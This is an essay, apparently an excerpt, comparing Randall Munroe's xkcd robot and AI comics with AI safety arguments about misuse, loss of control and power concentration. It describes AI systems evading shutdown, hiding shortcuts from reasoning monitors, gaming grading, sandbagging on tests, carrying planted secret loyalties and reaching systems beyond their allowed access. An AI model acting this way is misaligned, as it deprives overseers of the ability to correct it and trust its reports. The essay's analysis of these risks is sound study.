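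Asimov rearranged the laws before Munroe did. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that much of *I, Robot* is about the unintended consequences of reordering the laws or changing their strength. In one story, a robot with a strengthened third law circles a hazard indefinitely because its orders pull it in and its instinct for survival pushes it away. Munroe refers readers to Asimov's stories for his "balanced world", but plenty goes wrong in that world too.

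Two bloggers who reprinted the comic disagreed with Munroe's labels. One of them, Rad Geek, argues in the Rad Geek People's Daily post *Robot in Czech, Část Druhá* that Asimov's laws are a good device for stories, but that anyone who programmed them into an intelligent, sensitive robot would be creating a slave that could never refuse or revolt. Rad Geek thinks such a robot should be as free as a person to turn down a trip to Mars. The post therefore ranks the frustrating world, and even the terrifying standoff, as morally better than the balanced one, and says that owners who treat their robots as slaves "deserve to be frustrated or killed."

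Rad Geek shows that Munroe ranks the six worlds by how well they suit humans. But the argument depends on the robots having feelings, and one joke from a Mars rover in a comic is weak evidence that they do. Rad Geek is also too generous to the standoff, in which a car could starve a passenger who wants a newer one.

The second blogger doubted that robots which put obedience first must lead to a killbot hellscape, and called this fortunate because existing machines already more or less put obedience first. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) made a related point a year before the comic. It concludes that ordinary robots don't need the laws, since a car that brakes for obstacles protects people anyway, but that military robots and autonomous drones are "aiming explicitly at violating" them.

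The blogger is right that obedience alone doesn't cause a war. Someone also has to give the orders, with nobody able to stop them. Munroe leaves out that step here, as he does in *Robot Future*. The same blogger disliked the third law because a robot determined to survive could exploit any flaw in the other two, and advised against building machines that want to live, particularly enslaved ones. Rad Geek would free such a machine, and both bloggers oppose building one and then ordering it about.

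### A pile of linear algebra

Friendly uses of the comics are usually briefer. Munroe's most adaptable comic about AI is probably xkcd's *Machine Learning* (2017), in which a man with a canoe paddle stands on a heap that he calls his machine learning system. He explains that you pour data into "this big pile of linear algebra" and collect answers on the other side. If the answers are wrong, you stir the pile "until they start looking right." According to the title text, reproduced on explain xkcd, the pile gets mushy as it soaks up data.

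An effective altruist introduction to AI risk, entered in a contest for public materials on AI safety, reprints the comic while explaining how machine learning works. A system starts as an enormous equation full of random numbers. It tries a task and fails, an algorithm works out which way to shift each number to make the result slightly better, and the process repeats many times. Unlike the stirring in the comic, each shift has a direction, but it only makes the answers look better.

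The writers then go beyond the comic and conclude that a system whose answers look right in training may not have learned what its makers wanted. It may have learned something similar that the training examples can't distinguish from it, or it may give the right answers only while that serves some other aim. In one of their examples, researchers trained a system to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. The system learned to hide details of the photographs in the maps, too faintly for people to notice, and rebuilt the photographs from those hidden details.

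"Looking right" is a good short description of this problem, which probably explains the comic's appeal. But Munroe's joke is about how crude the method is. He doesn't suggest that the pile has aims of its own, and the argument for danger comes entirely from the introduction.

Students have used the same comic to make AI sound less impressive. *This is Your Machine Learning System?*, an entry in a Dartmouth folklore archive, records it as a meme that a student found on a Facebook page and sent to others studying the subject. The student said that people imagine "an actual artificial brain," when machine learning is more or less a pile of algebra. The person who collected the meme added that "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer for machine learning.

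The students and the effective altruists describe the method correctly. But a crude method can still produce very capable machines, such as the programs that taught themselves to beat the best human Go players. The comic doesn't show whether alarm is warranted, so reprinting it doesn't put Munroe on either side.

### The hiring algorithm and the robots' owners

*AI Hiring Algorithm*, the 2019 comic about software that favours applicants who want to expand its use, could interest both AI ethics writers and safety writers. The explain xkcd page on the comic treats it mainly as a response to AI ethics concerns. Companies and courts use software trained on past decisions to judge job applicants, borrowers and prisoners, and it can repeat the prejudices in those decisions even when it isn't given a person's race or age. The comic shows a slightly different problem, because its software is biased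 in favour of itself.

Readers on the wiki compared the comic with ideas from AI safety. One called the software a "slightly less stupid version of Roko's basilisk." The comparison fits because both AIs use incentives to recruit people who will help them, although the hiring software already exists and has jobs to give out, so it doesn't need to influence the past. Another reader preferred to compare it with the paperclip maximiser, a standard thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense.

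In the title text, the presenter is glad that Kate in research pushed for the analysis that exposed the software, but stops partway through calling her a great hire, because the software presumably chose her too. Readers disagreed about whether she had defeated it by luck or was still serving it somehow, but either way the company has let an AI system pick the people who check on it.

University of Virginia course slides from 2019 use xkcd's *AI Hiring Algorithm* as decoration rather than to make a point about AI. The comic appears in a long run of recent xkcd strips, next to one about whether it is Christmas.

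AI ethics and autonomous weapons writers seem to have rarely used *Robots* and *Robot Future*, though both comics would suit them. No prominent writer seems to have disputed *Robot Future* by name, although a reply in a talk or an old forum comment would be easy to miss.

Other writers have argued more fully for Munroe's conclusion. TWIML's *Boston Dynamics*, a commentary from a machine learning podcast, concludes that people will be a bigger worry than robots for some time. It argues that giving an armed robot autonomy is worrying because autonomy can multiply the damage and separates the person responsible from the act of killing. The second reason strengthens Munroe's case, since someone who never has to pull a trigger may find it easier to order a death.

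The nearest thing to a rebuttal is about self-awareness, which Munroe places just before the rebellion on his timeline. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom many rationalists read, discusses self-awareness in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* on Astral Codex Ten. A commenter thought that today's AI would never lead to superintelligence because algorithms don't become self-aware. Alexander replied that whatever people think self-awareness is needed for, "I bet non-self-aware computers can do it too." He wasn't writing about Munroe, who may have mentioned self-awareness only because robots in films acquire it before they rebel. But if Alexander is right, machines wouldn't need self-awareness to rebel, and the period that worries Munroe could be shorter than his timeline suggests.

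## Where Munroe and AI safety researchers disagree

Like Scott Alexander, most AI safety writers aren't responding to Munroe. Their disagreements with *Robot Future* appear only when a reader compares their work with the comic. Munroe hasn't defended his timeline, so his side of the argument is often just the best case a sympathetic reader could make for him.

### Whether an AI must be self-aware to escape control

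In *Robot Future*, AI becomes self-aware and rebels. Researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, think an AI could turn on its makers without becoming self-aware. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the case that AI could wipe out humanity, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish never goes easy on a weak opponent, and when an opponent blocks one of its plans, it switches to another. It does this without wanting anything in the human sense. MIRI calls this goal-oriented behaviour and expects companies to build more of it into AI, because a system that gave up at the first obstacle couldn't run a large engineering project.

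Now suppose a far more capable system has the goal of moving a ball up a hill. A person in the way is an obstacle, just like a wall. If someone switches the system off or changes its goal, the ball stays at the bottom. A good enough planner would therefore act to prevent both, even without a fear of death. It would also gather resources and influence, because those help with almost any goal.

This is dangerous only if the goal is wrong, and MIRI describes two ways that could happen. Developers might specify the goal badly and leave out things people care about. Or they might specify it well, but training might produce a different goal. MIRI compares the second failure with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to food until people invented junk food. MIRI considers the second failure more basic, since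 choosing a goal carefully doesn't help if nobody can train an AI to have it.

Stockfish doesn't resist being shut down, because its plans consist entirely of chess moves. The argument applies only to a system that represents, in some form, that it is a program and that people can turn it off. This is a thin kind of self-awareness, which doesn't require feeling anything. MIRI itself treats an AI's ability to notice that it is in training, and to plot against its evaluators, as a dangerous threshold. Munroe and MIRI nearly agree if he meant only this by "self-aware." If he meant the inner life that robots acquire in films, MIRI has the better argument, because the story of the ball doesn't depend on an inner life. The software in Munroe's own *AI Hiring Algorithm* also gains influence without any sign of one.

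Google has published a small, real example of training that made an AI system harder to supervise. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch misbehaviour, such as shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Cheng (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a page of brief LessWrong posts. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

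Those percentages are shares of a total number of shortcuts that was probably growing. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

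The model wasn't rebelling. Training strengthens whatever scores well, and reasoning that left out the shortcut scored better, which explains the omission without assuming that the model wanted to hide anything. The run was small and wasn't used to train any model that Google deployed. The figures contain no evidence that the model resisted correction or tried to gain power. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon itself didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training.

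The result matters because reading an AI's reasoning is one way people might catch a dangerous plan early. MIRI had warned that developers who reject dangerous-looking thoughts during training could drive them "underground." Something similar happened at Google by accident, and the example doesn't depend on the system being self-aware. A sympathetic reader of Munroe could add that people caused the accident.

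### Whether misuse comes first, and whether that makes it worse

Munroe shows killer robots that obey people arriving before ones that rebel. In computer crime, at least, serious misuse of AI did come before rebellion. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted a spying campaign that relied on its AI model, Claude. *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*, published by ISACA, a professional association for security and audit specialists, attributes the attacks to a group with Chinese backing. Claude agents, which can carry out long tasks by themselves, did 80–90% of the work in each operation, and people stepped in at only four to six decisions per intrusion.

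The danger came from the people giving the orders, as Munroe would expect. But Anthropic, not those people, built Claude, and it was trying to stop them. Anyone who followed Munroe's advice to be nervous about the people who can afford to build the machines would have worried about the wrong people.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were taking software designed for testing an organisation's own defences and running it on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers. The agency said these tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave a typical attacker no new capability and exploited no new kinds of weakness.

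The rise was recent. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, was still warning of an unprecedented rise in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne blamed weaknesses organisations had "tolerated for far too long."

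NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but will probably help them pursue those goals faster and on a larger scale. This fits Munroe's view that AI adds to the power of people who already mean harm. It is much weaker support for his scenario of killer robot swarms, because good security practice still works against most AI-assisted cyberattacks.

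The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is closer to *Robot Future*. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

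In this dispute, a government wouldn't promise not to use Claude to hunt protesters or spy on a whole population, which is a good reason to ask who will command such systems. The dispute doesn't show that anyone has used Claude this way. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that an elected government has more right than a company to decide what its forces do. Both sides are arguing about which people should have the power, and Munroe doesn't say which he would trust.

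AI systems have also gone beyond the limits their makers set. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are one example. According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Criminals and models that exceed their limits can therefore exploit the same security weaknesses.

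From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI was able to stop the work, so this wasn't loss of control in the full sense. But the pause began less than a year after Anthropic disrupted the spying campaign, so the gap between the two dangers on Munroe's timeline could be short.

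*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a LessWrong post from before the release of GPT-4, makes the fullest argument that misuse matters more because it comes first. It predicts that AI will improve step by step, so people will have systems capable of great harm well before anyone has a superintelligence. The image generator DALL-E, for example, refused to produce pornography or pictures of famous people, but people promptly used the open model Stable Diffusion for both when it arrived.

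The post responds to a charitable fund that had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15%, if anyone built human-level AI by 2070. The author objects that this figure quietly assumes humanity will get through the earlier period of misuse. The correction is a multiplication:

P(loss-of-control catastrophe) = P(we get through misuse) × P(loss-of-control catastrophe, if we get through)

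If we have a 90% chance of getting through, the 15% falls only to 13.5%, but the author puts the corrected figure well below 5%. The order of events alone would bring it under 5% only if our chance of getting through were less than one in three. The author gives other reasons for the low figure, including that defences against misuse might also make alignment easier and that governments might slow research. Those reasons have to account for most of the drop, and they would need an argument of their own.

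A commenter replied that misuse could keep us from ever facing a loss of control only if the misuse was catastrophic enough, and doubted that systems short of superintelligence could do that much damage. The author gave the example of a person who tells every new AI release to become superintelligent and destroy humanity, and argued that one release would eventually succeed, somewhat earlier than an AI with harmless instructions would cause a disaster. The commenter thought the two events would be so close together that preventing the first would delay disaster very little.

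In much of this disagreement, people confuse how soon a danger arrives with how bad it is. The following example, in which all the numbers are invented, separates the two.

| Invented danger | Could begin | Chance within 20 years | Deaths if it happens | Chance × deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals use AI to attack hospitals | Now | 90% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| A ruler with obedient weapons starts a world war | In 5 years | 2% | 1 billion | 20 million |
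| People lose control of a superintelligence | In 10 years | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million |

The hospitals need help soonest, but the expected harm from the superintelligence is almost 9,000 times as large. Misuse can be the larger problem, though. If the chance of the war were 10% instead of 2%, its expected harm would be 100 million deaths, the largest in the table.

A distant danger can also be urgent. If superintelligence were ten years away and protection against it took 15 years to develop, people should have started five years ago. Counting deaths also leaves out the harm to people who would live under a permanent dictatorship, which is a large part of what worries people who study power concentration.

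### Whether the two dangers can be separated

Munroe fears a future in which a ruler commands an army of robots. That future requires engineers to have made the robots obey, which is what much of AI safety research aims to do. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that safety researchers aim for human control partly because it seems much easier than making an AI morally good. The post suggests that some other traits that lead to good behaviour might be about as easy to train as obedience. If researchers achieve only obedience, they will have prevented the rebellion in *Robot Future* but not a ruler's use of obedient robots, which is the part that worries Munroe.

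LessWrong members have argued over what follows from this. One wrote that an AI under human control would be as deadly to the average person as one that had escaped. A commenter objected that the risk of misuse doesn't refute the danger of AI acting on its own. In the commenter's view, misuse becomes important if alignment is very easy, but well-behaved owners won't save anyone if it is hard. They saw little use in asking which danger is worse and thought people had to deal with both, since nobody gets a second try after extinction.

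The first writer accepted that AI might escape, but argued that this danger adds to the danger from people who own obedient machines. People tend to tolerate some risk of catastrophe because they expect everyone to share the benefits if it doesn't happen. But the owners of obedient machines might no longer need other people's labour or consent, and then most people would bear the risk with little hope of the reward.

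That is a strong argument against counting on shared benefits, but the writer also claimed the technology was guaranteed to kill the average person, which is far too strong. Elsewhere on the forum, a more optimistic member pointed out that generosity would take almost no effort from the owner of a superintelligence, who could just tell it to improve everyone's life. But rulers have been cruel before when kindness would have been easy, so this only shows that a good outcome would be easy for the owner to bring about.

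A commenter on *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* proposed a thought experiment about two buttons. The first makes every government cooperate on AI safety but leaves the technical problem unsolved. The second provides a program that would align any AI to the satisfaction of whoever pressed the button, but leaves people as they are. The commenter preferred the first because, with the second, you would have to wait for "Magma Corp" to build a superintelligence that maximises its profits and then ask the company to let you take it over. Another member chose the second because cooperating governments might still fail to find a solution. Safe AI requires both a working alignment method and owners who are willing to use it.

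The Pentagon dispute shows that even the meaning of obedience depends on who gives the orders. The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If Claude refused an order to help with mass surveillance, Anthropic might call that good alignment, while the commander who gave the order might call it loss of control.

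Research on power concentration has brought part of the safety community close to Munroe's concern. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the effective altruist career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Their leaders have to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. With AI workers, a small group wouldn't have to persuade anyone, so AI could remove this check on power as well as the one provided by soldiers who might refuse to fire.

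Hadshar describes several ways to stage a coup with military AI. Officials might train the systems to obey a head of state instead of the law, or a hostile country might hack them. Someone at an AI company could also give them a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally until that person needed them. Even without a coup, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to look after citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needed.

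In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a company called Apex AI never has to seize power openly, so its rise would be harder to notice than the killer robots in Munroe's comic. Its systems draft the government's proposals, evaluate the options and filter the news. When the president tries to block a merger, the systems forecast economic collapse, and the plan is quietly dropped.

There are good reasons to doubt that things would go this far. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never suffer coups and that someone who seized one government would still be far from ruling the world. Competition could also leave many groups with equally powerful AI. Only a few dozen people were working on the problem when Hadshar wrote, so researchers know little about which remedies would work.

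Secret loyalties make misuse especially hard to distinguish from loss of control. The army would see its weapons turn against it, even though they were following the orders of the person who planted the loyalty. Hadshar recommends audits of what AI systems have learned to pursue. An audit that can find a deliberately planted goal might also find one that training produced by accident.

Misuse tests can also depend on a model's honesty. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses misuse and loss of control separately, but its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse includes a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. If a model hides its abilities, its developers can't tell how much it would help a terrorist.

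Despite this overlap, 80,000 Hours ranks an AI takeover above power concentration, and MIRI thinks who owns the AI will hardly matter. In MIRI's view, developers are so far from being able to give a superintelligence any chosen goal that a tyrant couldn't make one serve him and would die with everyone else. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively, and MIRI wants them to halt development.

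That number is a judgement that depends heavily on alignment staying as hard as MIRI thinks it is. Other LessWrong members believe the problem has become noticeably easier over the past decade and that people can probably keep reasonably capable systems under control.

Munroe's worry supports a ban for a different reason, which doesn't depend on the 90% figure. If a superintelligence would leave most people at the mercy of either its owners or, if it disobeyed them, the machine itself, then people who will never own one have little reason to want it built. But somebody would have to enforce the ban, and enforcement is also a form of power. In Hadshar's scenario, power concentrates faster when the US government puts all the country's AI development under a single council. Even a fair and complete ban on superintelligence wouldn't cover the swarms in *Robot Future*, which have to be unstoppable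 but not smarter than people.
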